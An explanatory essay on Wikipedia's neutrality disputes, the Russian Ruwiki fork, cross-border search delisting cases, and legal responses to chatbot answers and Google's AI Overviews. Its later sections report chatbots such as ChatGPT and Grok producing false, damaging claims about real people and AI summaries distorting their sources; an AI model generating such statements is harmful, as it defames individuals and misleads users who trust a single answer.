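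Klein was right about what the committee had left undone, but the source restriction was more useful than it may sound because it took away the group's power to decide which sources were reliable. The Croatian administrators had kept that power for a decade. The English edition also had an elected body that could impose such a rule, which the Croatian dissenters lacked.

### Chinese Wikipedia

The Foundation moved much faster on the Chinese edition. In September 2021 it banned seven users and removed administrator or other special powers from twelve more, most of them connected to a group of editors in mainland China. The Chinese government had blocked every language edition since 2019, so the group needed special software to reach the site. European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* describes the case as an infiltration that the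 Foundation investigated for nearly a year.

The Foundation acted mainly to protect people, and only secondarily over article content. Editors in Hong Kong had reported threats, including talk of giving their names to the national security police. The Foundation also referred to manipulated elections, but did not say that the Chinese government had directed the group. Wikipedia normally keeps a public record of how it settles disputes, but in this case the Foundation published little of its evidence, for fear of identifying those at risk. The banned editors rejected the accusations, and outsiders can't really judge who was right.

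### The Turkish block

Turkey's government blocked all editions of Wikipedia in April 2017 because it objected to passages in two English articles that described Turkish support for jihadist groups in Syria. A government cannot block individual articles without also blocking millions of others, because Wikipedia encrypts its connections and internet providers can see only that someone is visiting the site, not which article they are reading.

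The Foundation refused to remove the passages and challenged the block in the Turkish courts. In December 2019 the Constitutional Court ruled, by ten votes to six, that the block violated freedom of expression. Turkey restored access in January 2020.

Microsoft had taken Kurdistan off its maps everywhere because it wanted to keep selling software in Turkey. The Foundation sells nothing in Turkey, so the government had much less to threaten it with. But because the Foundation held firm, readers in Turkey lost the encyclopedia for almost three years, including the overwhelming majority of articles, to which their government had no objection. The outcome also depended on a court willing to rule against the government. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) mentions Turkey alongside China, where no court has lifted the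 block.

### ANI v. Wikimedia

In India, Asian News International (ANI), a large news agency, sued the Foundation for defamation in the Delhi High Court. The English Wikipedia's article about ANI had reported accusations that the agency had served as a propaganda tool for the government. Singh's *ANI vs Wikipedia* dates the suit to July 9, 2024.

ANI also wanted to know who had written the passage, and the court ordered the Foundation to disclose details of three editors. When ANI complained that the Foundation had not done so, the judge issued a notice for contempt of court. Newslaundry's *Delhi High Court orders Wikipedia to remove edits on ANI page* (2025) reports that the Foundation then agreed, as a compromise, to deliver the legal papers to the three editors itself, so that ANI would not learn their names. According to *Asian News International v. Wikimedia Foundation*, Wikipedia's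 own article on the case, the judge was to receive the editors' email details in a sealed envelope.

Anonymity matters a great deal to editors in some countries. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that repressive governments have sent volunteers to penal colonies. Editors elsewhere have a milder form of this worry. UTS's *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view* (2025) recounts that a conservative think tank in the United States planned to target volunteers whom it accused of promoting antisemitic content. The prospect of being named in a lawsuit may be enough to frighten an editor off an article.

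In October 2024 the High Court called Wikipedia's model "dangerous" because anyone could edit a page. It also ordered the removal of the article about the lawsuit, which the Foundation took down worldwide while it appealed. On April 2, 2025, a judge ordered the Foundation to remove the disputed statements from the article about ANI and to unlock it. Two other judges upheld most of this order six days later.

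The Supreme Court reversed both decisions. In April it set aside the order about the disputed statements as too broad, but allowed ANI to ask the High Court for a narrower one. In May it ruled that removing the article about the lawsuit had been disproportionate, and the article came back. JURIST's *India Supreme Court reverses takedown order against Wikimedia on free speech grounds* (2025) reports that the two judges relied on the constitutional right to free speech and the public's right to scrutinize the courts. The defamation claim itself still seems to be undecided, as no final judgment had been made public by December 2026.

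### Ruwiki

Anyone may copy Wikipedia's text and software, change them and publish the result. In June 2023 Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched Ruwiki. It began as a copy of the Russian Wikipedia, and Ruwiki's editors then changed the copy to comply with Russian law.

Trokhymovych and colleagues compared Ruwiki with the Russian Wikipedia article by article, using data from May to September 2023. They looked up about 1.9 million Russian Wikipedia titles on Ruwiki, which had copied each article version's identification number along with its text. If the latest Ruwiki version also appeared in the Russian Wikipedia's history, nobody at Ruwiki had edited the article. Otherwise, the researchers compared the latest Ruwiki version with the last version the two sites had in common.

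| Articles on Ruwiki | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copies | about 1,874,000 | 97.33% |
| Changed by Ruwiki's editors | 33,664 | 1.75% |
| Deleted or inaccessible | 17,745 | 0.92% |

Ruwiki's editors changed the text of just over half of the articles they altered. In the rest, they changed only formatting, references, images or labels.

Ruwiki changed fewer than one article in fifty, but those articles accounted for 14.2 percent of all page views on the Russian Wikipedia. They were also contentious, since Wikipedia's editors undid changes to them almost twice as often as they did in the articles that Ruwiki left alone. Ruwiki's editors had changed 77.5 percent of the articles connected with both Russia and Ukraine.

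To find out what the changes were about, the researchers had a language model summarize each one in at most 40 words. A program then grouped similar summaries, and the model named the groups and sorted the summaries that didn't fit any group. The resulting classification covers about 91 percent of the changed articles.

| Subject of the changes | Share |
|---|---|
| Moving occupied places from Ukraine to Russia | 24.2% |
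| Updating labels and templates | 18.2% |
| Labels on cultural topics, including age warnings | 11.8% |
| Wording about the war in Ukraine | 11.2% |
| Removing notices that told editors to take care | 10.4% |
| Sanctions against Russian people and companies | 8.2% |
| Russian rules on medicines | 5.3% |
| LGBT rights and history | 0.5% |
| Other | 10.2% |

The three groups about the war and its consequences add up to nearly 44 percent, or some 13,000 articles. Many of the edits were simple substitutions. "Donetsk Oblast," the Ukrainian province, became the "Donetsk People's Republic," and words such as "invasion" and "war" disappeared. Ruwiki's editors removed the category "Temporarily occupied territories of Ukraine" from 920 articles and a category for people under sanctions from 1,412. As on the Croatian edition, the choice of sources also changed. Editors often deleted references to Ukrainian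 government websites and added Russian official ones.

The count of changed articles is reliable because it comes from comparing version numbers. The percentages for each subject are less reliable. At first only 78 percent of the summaries fitted their groups, and for the group on LGBT topics the figure was under 2 percent. After the corrections the overall figure rose to 92 percent, but the model that had written the summaries also did the grading. The study did not cover articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch, and it describes only the site's first months. The page views come from the Russian Wikipedia, so they measure interest in these subjects rather than Ruwiki's readership.

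The researchers suspect that Ruwiki pays many of its editors. Its activity fell sharply at weekends, and 53 percent of its edits came on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC (11:00 to 20:00 in Moscow), compared with 40 percent on the Russian Wikipedia. The weekend drop is the better evidence, because the difference in weekday percentages could also arise from the Russian Wikipedia having more editors in other time zones.

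A copied encyclopedia can gain readers' trust more easily than one a government commissions from scratch. Anyone who checks Ruwiki on chemistry or medieval history will usually find exactly the same content as in the Russian Wikipedia, and may then trust Ruwiki on Donetsk. Russia had not blocked the original by the time of the study, so a suspicious reader could still compare the two. Medeyko has also announced plans to use Ruwiki's text to train language models, whose users would have no second version to compare.

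### A common neutrality standard

In March 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation set up a working group of experienced editors and trustees to strengthen neutrality policies across the language editions. The idea followed a workshop at which people who administer these policies described how hard it was to apply unclear or underdeveloped rules. The Foundation did not publicize the plan well. According to The Signpost, nobody had mentioned it on the English Wikipedia's noticeboard for neutrality disputes by early April.

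That summer the Foundation published a comparison of the policies in different editions and guidance for researchers who study neutrality. The Wikimedia Foundation (2025) announced both in an update on its August board meeting and promised a proposal for common standards. Risker (2026) explains in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* that younger editions often had no written policy, or just a link to another edition's page. The link usually led to the English policy, which had grown long and complicated over two decades. Leaders of small editions told the working group they lacked the time and experience to write their own.

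The guidance for researchers attracted the sharpest criticism. UTS objected that the Foundation, which had previously advised only on matters such as privacy and ethics, was now telling researchers how to study its own site. An essay for the Institute of Network Cultures' *How to Study Wikipedia's Neutrality* (2025) went further, objecting to an institution setting limits for the people who hold it to account, though not to Wikipedia's lack of neutrality.

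The Foundation has an obvious interest in how researchers measure its neutrality. But its guidance does not legally bind universities, and volunteers had asked for some of the advice. After the case about Poland, the arbitrators had asked the Foundation for a paper on good practice in writing about Wikipedia's editors. Guidance on protecting volunteers from exposure is easier to defend than guidance on measuring bias, which critics are right to treat with more suspicion.

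The working group presented its standard to editors on June 17, 2026. The text is a few sentences long and requires articles to be impartial and to reflect the range of knowledge in reliable published sources. Neither a consensus of editors nor any other policy can override it. All editions have to follow the principle and are encouraged to document it by writing a policy, providing guidelines or referring to the common text. Risker told English editors that they would not have to change anything, because their own policy already covered all of it.

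An editor, ToBeFree, replied that there is no neutral point of view, and that "consensus" often comes down to a vote, whose result will naturally differ between editions. A global rule that depends on the same process would not fix this. The objection is too sweeping about neutrality, since some articles are plainly fairer than others, but it is strong on enforcement. The Croatian administrators had broken several of Wikipedia's fundamental principles, and everyone who complained knew which ones. Clearer wording would not have removed them from office. The proposed standard lists no penalties and does not specify who decides whether an edition has broken it.

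It could still help the next group of dissenters a little. They would have a short text in their own language that the local majority had no right to vote away. Outsiders could support them without first studying local policy, though the dissenters would still have to find someone willing to act.

The timing was also poor, because many volunteers were angry with the Foundation for refusing to recognize a staff union without a secret ballot. Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union*, counted well over 1,200 signatures on each of two petitions supporting the union. In August an editor asked the Foundation's chief executive to resign, and more than 200 people joined the discussion, according to Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49 (2026), in *Again and Again*. The discussion of the neutrality standard was due to close on July 15, but neither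 of these August roundups of community news mentioned a result, and the Foundation does not appear to have announced one by December 2026.

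## How far a removal order reaches, 2014 to 2026

When the Delhi High Court objected to Wikipedia's article about the ANI lawsuit, the Wikimedia Foundation took the article down worldwide. By then, Google had spent years in court over whether Europeans could demand that links be removed from its search results worldwide.

### The Google Spain ruling

Mario Costeja González first asked the newspaper *La Vanguardia* to stop showing its old notice about his debts. The newspaper refused, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-131/12, Google Spain*. Spain's data protection authority sided with the newspaper, which had been legally required to print the notice, but told Google to remove its links to the notice. Google challenged the order in court, and the Spanish judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, to interpret the law.

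On May 13, 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine is responsible for the personal data in its results, even though other people wrote the pages. A person can therefore send a request directly to the search engine and turn to the authorities if it refuses (*Judgment in Case C-131/12*, 2014). This is usually called the right to be forgotten, though it is more precisely delisting, which removes a link from search results while the page stays online.

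The right covers information that is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive. It applies even if the page is accurate and lawful, and the person doesn't have to show that the link caused harm. Privacy normally outweighs the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for the person's name. An exception applies if the public has a strong reason to know, for instance because the person is a politician.

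Google delists a page only for searches that include the person's name. Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* gives the example of an article about John Smith's trip to Paris. After delisting, the article no longer appears in a search for "john smith," but still appears in a search for "trip to paris."

### Who decides, and how often Google agrees

Google makes the first decision on a removal request. Software sorts requests and settles some straightforward ones. Trained reviewers, including outside contractors, handle others, and difficult cases go to senior staff and lawyers. If Google refuses, the person can ask a national data protection authority to review the decision.

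The company publishes short descriptions of some cases. It delisted 12 pages about an Austrian who had faced legal proceedings, later dropped, over banned nationalist lyrics on a fraternity's invitation. Its reason was that the person had been a student with no political role. It refused to delist four news articles about a Belgian sentenced in 2006 to seven years in prison for raping and abusing minors. It also refused a Bulgarian politician's request to delist 11 pages, although some mentioned the politician's sexual orientation.

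Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* reports 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 links up to mid-February 2025. Google had decided on about 5.9 million of those links and delisted 51.3 percent of them. New requests rose from about 119,000 in 2019 to 177,000 in 2024. Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026) reports that requests from Poland rose from 13,800 in 2024 to about 24,200 in 2025, and that Google approved about half.

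In February 2018 the overall acceptance rate was 43.4 percent, according to Fortune (2018). Both percentages are running totals since 2014, so Google must have accepted about 56 percent of the links it reviewed between the two dates. The rate would rise if people filled in the form better, because Google counts duplicate requests and broken addresses as refusals, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean Google became more generous.

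Private individuals made about 91 percent of the delisting requests that Google has classified since 2016, and politicians and officials made under 2 percent. But Search Engine Land reported in 2018 that the 1,000 most frequent requesters, mostly law firms and reputation management agencies, accounted for 14.6 percent of requests and 20.8 percent of delistings.

Publishers have a weaker position than the people who make requests. Google tries to notify a website's owner when it delists a page, and the owner can ask for another review, but Google does not reveal who made the request. Searchers learn even less, because Google's European notice says only that it may have removed some results, whereas the first removal notices in Germany gave the number missing. The European notice appears for most searches for a name, whether or not Google has removed anything. Google has a good reason to show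 it so widely, because if it appeared only on affected searches, everyone could infer that the person had something to hide.

### France asks for worldwide removal

At first Google delisted links only on its European domains, such as google.fr and google.de. On May 21, 2015, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered it to delist them on every version of its search engine. Google refused. After the deadline passed, it offered to add geoblocking, which would use IP addresses to hide the link from anyone in the requester's country, whichever domain they used.

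For a link about someone living in France, the three approaches work like this:

| What Google does | User in Paris | User in Berlin | User in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delists on European domains | Hidden on google.fr, visible on google.com | Hidden on google.de, visible on google.com | Visible on google.com |
| Adds geoblocking in France | Hidden on every domain | Hidden on google.de, visible on google.com | Visible on google.com |
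| Delists worldwide | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

The CNIL found the second approach insufficient and fined Google 100,000 euros in March 2016. Google appealed to France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the CNIL but agreed with much of its case. The court accepted that worldwide delisting would protect people fully, and that a search made outside the EU could have "immediate and substantial effects" on someone inside it. EU lawmakers could therefore require worldwide delisting.

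The judges found that EU lawmakers had not required search engines to delist links worldwide. Many countries do not recognize a right to delisting, and the balance between privacy and freedom of information varies around the world. EU legislation had set that balance only for Europe and had created no procedure for regulators to weigh the interests of people elsewhere. Google therefore had to delist links for users in all EU countries, but EU law did not require it to do so for users elsewhere. It also had to prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from reaching the links by searching for the person's name.

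The Court left two matters to national authorities. The first was the balance within Europe, because the public's interest in a link may differ between EU countries. Regulators are supposed to cooperate on a single decision in such cases. The second was worldwide removal, which EU law neither required nor forbade. A national regulator or court could still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information under its own country's standards. DataGuidance reported that the CNIL stressed this point in its response.

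The Conseil d'État annulled the CNIL's fine in March 2020, partly because no French statute provided for delisting outside the EU.

### The Canadian order

Two years before the European ruling, Canada's Supreme Court had upheld a worldwide removal order against Google. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of relabeling its products and using its trade secrets to make a competing one. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from google.ca, but Datalink moved its products to new pages, and most of its customers were outside Canada. A court then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide.

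In *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the worldwide removal order by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that an order limited to Canada would not stop the harm, and that Google could easily comply. It added that Google could ask the Canadian courts to change the order if complying would break another country's law. Google went to a federal court in California, which ruled that November that the order could not be enforced in the United States. A judge in British Columbia then refused to change the order, because the American ruling did not mean that complying would break American law.

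The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Most countries prohibit what Datalink was accused of, so hiding its websites in Brazil or Japan was unlikely to deprive people there of anything their own law protected. But Americans have a constitutional right to publish an accurate newspaper notice, and a worldwide delisting ordered in Europe would make that notice harder for other Americans to find.

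### Is local removal too weak, or global removal too strong?

The CNIL's best argument was that people could easily get around local removal. That was true when Google delisted only on European domains, because a user in Paris could just go to google.com. Geoblocking makes it harder, because the user needs a virtual private network (VPN) to send their internet traffic through another country. Few people would do that out of curiosity, but an employer or a hostile former partner might, and they may be the people someone most wants to keep from finding the results.

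Geoblocking also doesn't affect searches by people who are actually abroad. If a French engineer gets a page about an old scandal delisted in Europe and then applies for a job in New York, a recruiter there can still find the page by searching for the engineer's name. *Google v. CNIL*, a commentary in the journal *European Papers*, describes this sort of boundary as a struggle for the Court, because the right to be forgotten is "inextricably linked to the borderless internet." Worldwide delisting would remove the page from searches for the name, but the page would still be online, and a recruiter could find it by searching for the employer and the year of the scandal.

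Google and its supporters argued that worldwide orders would let the strictest country decide what everyone could find. Russia's delisting law, for example, took effect in 2016 and has no general exception for public figures or the public interest. If France could use its privacy law to hide a page from Canadians, Russia could demand the same for an article about one of its officials.

Google might not obey such an order. Yahoo's case suggested that a country's power over a company depends largely on the property and business the company has there. The main risk is therefore that countries with both strict laws and large markets will set the rules for everyone. The Delhi case shows that this can happen to an encyclopedia too.

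The Court's compromise seems reasonable for accurate information about private people. People in New York can still find the information about the engineer, but a worldwide order would let one country's judges decide what readers abroad can find, even though those readers can't vote there or take part in the case. Worldwide orders are easier to defend when the conduct is illegal almost everywhere, as in Equustek's case.

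### The end of country domains

During the French case, Google announced that it would now choose the country version of Search and Maps by the user's location, whatever web address they typed (Kao, 2017, *Making search results more local and relevant*). An Australian who flew to New Zealand would get New Zealand's results there and Australia's back home. Users could still choose another country in the settings, and a line at the bottom of the results page named the version in use. Kao said the change was for convenience, because about one in five searches was related to location.

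The old domains stayed in use for several more years, though they no longer led to different versions. Google's *Here's an update on our use of country code top-level domains* (2025) announced that the company would redirect them all to google.com. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Begins Migrating Off Country Specific ccTLDs* (2025) reported that the redirects had begun for some users on May 16, with an example from Austria. Google said both times that it was not changing how it handled its obligations under national law.

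For users, the 2017 change mattered more. Until then, anyone with two browser windows could repeat Zittrain and Edelman's comparison of Google's country versions in a minute. Today a user has to know about the region setting, and even that doesn't reveal links that Google blocks by location, so a reliable comparison requires a VPN or a helper in another country.

Restoring the old comparison without weakening delisting would be hard. The access to google.com that let researchers see what was missing also let everyone else reach links that a court had told Google to hide. Google could disclose more without restoring that access, for example by publishing for each country how many links it hides and under which laws. Its privacy figures already do part of this, but they don't help anyone check a particular search.

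### When a chatbot makes the statement

Costeja González wanted Google to stop linking to a newspaper notice that was true. People who object to a chatbot's answer usually have a different complaint. Chatbots often invent damaging statements that nobody has published, so there is no page to take down or link to delist.

The falsehood is also hard to find inside the system. Pre-training adjusts billions of numbers in an LLM to improve its text predictions. Information about a person isn't stored in a single record, so engineers can't look up a name and correct the entry.

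In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy at the end of March. One of the authority's conditions for lifting the order was that people could have false information about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was impossible. ChatGPT returned in late April with a way to request erasure. OpenAI told the authority that correcting inaccuracies was not technically possible at the time.

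In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy organization, complained to Austria's data protection regulator about OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. EU law requires companies to keep personal data accurate. OpenAI said it could block answers about the person, but could not block the date alone without suppressing other information. The Austrian regulator passed the complaint to Ireland's because OpenAI now offered ChatGPT in Europe through an Irish company. The Irish regulator was still handling it in March 2025.

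That month noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, about a much worse mistake. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The reply also correctly gave his hometown and the number and sex of his children.

A company has three main ways to deal with such a statement:

- It can filter the name. A separate program checks the chatbot's text and stops the reply when the name appears.
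- It can rely on retrieval, so that the model answers from documents it fetches when someone asks. If those documents are wrong, their publishers can correct them.
- It can retrain the model, either from the start without certain documents or with extra training on the disputed point.

Name filtering is the quickest and crudest of these methods. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT always stopped with an error instead of writing "David Mayer." OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and fixed the problem. Other names still stopped the chatbot, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Zittrain, who had helped expose Google's filters. OpenAI gave no reason in the error message, though it has since promised to mark omissions.

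A filter like this reaches much further than the CNIL's order would have. Delisting removes one page from searches for one name, while the filter blocked every statement about anyone with that name, true or false, apparently in every country. No court had ordered the filter. Users could at least tell that something was wrong, unlike German searchers in 2002.

Retrieval worked better for Holmen. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer described him as a murderer. But noyb objected that the false story might still be in the model and could reappear when ChatGPT answered without searching. Retrieval also creates a gap in the right to be forgotten. If Google delists a page, a chatbot that uses another search index can still find it, so the person may have to send a separate request to each company.

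A search company can check whether a link is gone by running the search again. Removing a falsehood from a chatbot's answers is harder. Retraining the model is slow and expensive, and deleting documents from the training data does not help much when none of them contained the falsehood. Extra training on that one fact is cheaper, but the company cannot easily prove that the old answer will never return when someone words the question differently.

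### Defamation claims

Some people have used defamation law instead, with mixed results. Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact helped expose the bribery. He later dropped the matter, after a newer version stopped repeating the claim.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarize a lawsuit, and the summary included a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given the chatbot's warnings about errors and what Riehl already knew. She also found that Walters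 had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

The ruling is less useful to AI companies than it may appear, because Riehl was an unusually skeptical reader who could check the lawsuit himself. A landlord who asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant may believe the answer and choose someone else without telling anyone, so the tenant would never find out.

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. He said in his complaint that Meta had responded by blocking his name but that false statements still got through. The two sides settled in August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. The settlement set no legal precedent, and most people defamed by a chatbot don't have a large enough following to get such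 an offer.

The Hamburg Regional Court was stricter. In September 2025 it issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a post on the social network X, in which the account of xAI's chatbot Grok claimed that the campaign group Campact was funded with taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement, whereas search engines usually argue in their defense that someone else wrote the page. The injunction barred xAI from repeating the claim, so the company had to find a way to keep Grok from generating it again, even in different words.

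These outcomes fit the older pattern in which the same words have different legal consequences in different countries. But they don't yet settle where a correction has to apply. A company could hide the disputed answer only in Germany, as Google does with links, but it would be strange to defend showing people elsewhere a statement it knew to be false.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

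The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, puts its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*).

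By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to elections, public security, minors and fundamental rights, among other things. It must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. These duties concern risks across the whole service and don't provide a procedure for correcting one answer, so people like Holmen must still rely on data protection or defamation law.

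It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because the chat interface does not always search the web. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not yet decided this. ChatGPT gave the false answers about Holmen and Walters before it had its search function, so duties limited to search would not cover answers like these, which have no source to correct.

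The rules on data access could restore some of what users lost when Google's country versions became harder to compare. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request internal data from OpenAI to study such risks, and that others, including researchers at nonprofits, will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, is already using the rules to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries draw readers away from news sites.

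## From lists of links to single answers, 2012 to 2026

For years Google answered most questions with links, and if a page was wrong, Google could fairly say that someone else had written it. In May 2012 it launched the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things, and began showing some of these facts in a panel beside the search results. Search engineers call this a direct answer, a single statement that replaces a list of sources or appears above it. Google later added answers copied from web pages, a voice assistant that read out one reply, and summaries written by an LLM.

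### How a fact gets into the panel

The Knowledge Graph breaks information into short statements, each with a thing, a property and a value. Ford and Graham (2016), in *Provenance, Power and Place*, use Johannesburg as an example. Its country is South Africa, its founding year is 1886, and it is an instance of a city. A computer can combine millions of these statements, for instance to list South African cities by age, without interpreting prose.

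According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Google said it took facts from public sources such as Wikipedia, the CIA World Factbook and Freebase, an open database it owned, and added what it learned from people's searches. Also in 2012, the Wikimedia projects got a similar database, Wikidata, which anyone can edit and which lets the language editions of Wikipedia share facts such as a city's population. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all draw on it, as *Wikidata as Semantic Infrastructure* notes, so one entry can affect what several companies tell their users.

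Many facts lost their sources when they were added to Wikidata. Volunteers' programs had copied most of its entries from Wikipedia, and in 2016 half of its statements had no source. Another 30 percent named only Wikipedia, without identifying the article. Wikidata's license also lets companies reuse the data without crediting anyone.

Ford and Graham looked up the population of Oxford on Google and found a figure with no source. When they clicked on it, Google showed the same number in larger type and a link to the Wikipedia article, which gave a different, more recent figure. Google had probably copied an older version of the article, but a user had no way to tell.

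### Jerusalem

The status of Jerusalem is a harder test than a population figure, which does little harm when it is outdated. Israel calls the city its capital, the Palestinians claim it as theirs, and most governments keep their embassies elsewhere. *Semantic Cities* (Graham 2016) describes how Graham and Ford compared the Arabic, Hebrew and English Wikipedia articles on the city, with a translator's help, and then looked at its entries in Wikidata, Freebase and Google.

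The articles had room to explain who claimed what, but Google's panel simply called Jerusalem the capital of Israel. Graham criticized this in the online magazine Slate. Readers also had fewer ways to check or challenge the statement at each step.

| Where the fact appears | What the reader gets | Source | How to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | Sentences that can attribute each claim | Often a footnote | Edit the article or argue on its talk page |
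| Wikidata entry | Short statements | Missing for half of all statements in 2016 | Edit the entry, which all languages share |
| Google's panel | A phrase or a number | Often missing | Fill in a feedback form |

The feedback form had a "Wrong?" link above the word "Jerusalem," but people who used it got no reply. Ford and Graham also quote Google's statement on a help page that feedback "won't directly influence the ranking of any single page." This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because it is about ranking, not facts in the panel. The lack of a reply matters more, because on Wikipedia even an editor who loses an argument about Jerusalem can read the reasons.

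Graham (2015) argued in Slate that there can be several truths about Jerusalem, "all of which are hard to fold into a single database entry." This is more true of the panel than of the database, since Wikidata lets editors list Jerusalem as the capital of both Israel and Palestine, give a source for each claim, and note who disputes it. Much of the nuance is therefore lost when a company decides what to display. The panel had only one line, whereas Wikipedia's editors can divide an article between views under the due weight rule.

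The study explains well how panels drop a dispute, but it can't show how often they do, because it covers one exceptionally contested city and its screenshots are about ten years old.

### Answers copied from web pages

In 2014 Google began placing "featured snippets" above its results. Its software picks a page that seems to answer the question, copies a short passage from it and adds a link. Earlier research cited in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found that questions often trigger snippets and that Wikipedia is their most common source. Snippets are more transparent than the panel because the reader can see which page the text came from.

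But the software often picked a passage that agreed with the wording of the question. Danny Sullivan, Google's spokesman on search, admitted in January 2018 that asking whether reptiles were good pets and asking whether they were bad pets produced contradictory snippets. On a political dispute, people on each side would tend to see snippets that supported their own view.

Voice assistants made such mistakes worse because users had no other results to look at. In March 2017, users found that when they asked Google's smart speaker whether Barack Obama was planning a coup, it read out a conspiracy site's claim that he might be. Google removed the answer and soon made it easier to report bad snippets. But several sources take time to read out and can be hard to follow. *Presenting Web Search Results over a Speech-Only Channel with Minimal Cognitive Load* (Versteeg and Hauff, 2020) tested three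 ways of speaking search results to find the one that demanded the least mental effort from listeners.

In 2022 Google announced that it was checking whether its snippets agreed with other high-quality pages. It also said it was showing 40 percent fewer snippets for questions with a false premise, such as "When did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln?" Checking for agreement should catch a lone conspiracy site, but it is less useful for a question like Jerusalem's status as a capital, where good sources describe a disagreement.

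### The dilemma of the direct answer

The computer scientists Martin Potthast, Matthias Hagen and Benno Stein named this problem in *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021). Users apparently prefer direct answers, which are faster and more convenient, but they lose more than one might expect because they can no longer compare sources or notice that another answer exists. Search companies face a dilemma too, since users want the feature that makes each mistake more damaging.

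There is a good case for direct answers, since someone who wants to know the height of a mountain gains nothing from comparing ten websites. Search engineers call it "good abandonment" when a user leaves without clicking because the results page already contained the answer. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) warns that neither a click nor its absence reliably shows whether a search succeeded. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) summarizes two randomized experiments in which LLM-based search halved the time people needed for a task. People were about as accurate as with ordinary search when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

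A list of links also doesn't guarantee balance. In December 2016 the first Google result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a page on the neo-Nazi site Stormfront that gave reasons why it supposedly hadn't. Google had removed Stormfront from its German results years before. A direct answer of "yes" would have been far better. The argument for letting readers compare sources is strongest when the sources really disagree or the direct answer is wrong.

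### AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews in the United States. These are summaries that an LLM writes from pages the search engine has retrieved, and they usually appear at the top of the results. Unlike a snippet, which quotes one page, an overview can combine several pages into text that none of their authors wrote. This weakens Google's old defense against liability.

Within days, users were sharing overviews that recommended eating rocks, based on a satirical article, and putting glue on pizza, based on an old joke on the forum Reddit. In a more serious failure reported by the Associated Press, Google was asked how many US presidents had been Muslim and answered that there had been one, Barack Obama. It cited a chapter in an academic book that discussed this false theory without endorsing it. The overview left out the source's caveat, much as the panel had done with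 Jerusalem, but here the caveat was the whole point of the source.

Liz Reid, Google's head of search, responded at the end of that month with a list of changes. Google would detect nonsensical questions better, use less satire and less advice from forums, and show overviews less often where they had not helped. It already avoided them for hard news. These changes mostly affect which questions get an overview and which pages it uses, and don't ensure that the LLM reports a page correctly. Aral and colleagues describe an overview that warned of infections and bleeding after abortions, although the study it drew on had found those risks in women who had not had abortions.

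Google nonetheless expanded the feature quickly. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries across 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. The number of countries with AI Overviews rose from 7 to 229, and the share of US queries that produced one rose from 42 to 67 percent. Since the queries were identical, the increase must have come from Google, not from changes in what people asked.

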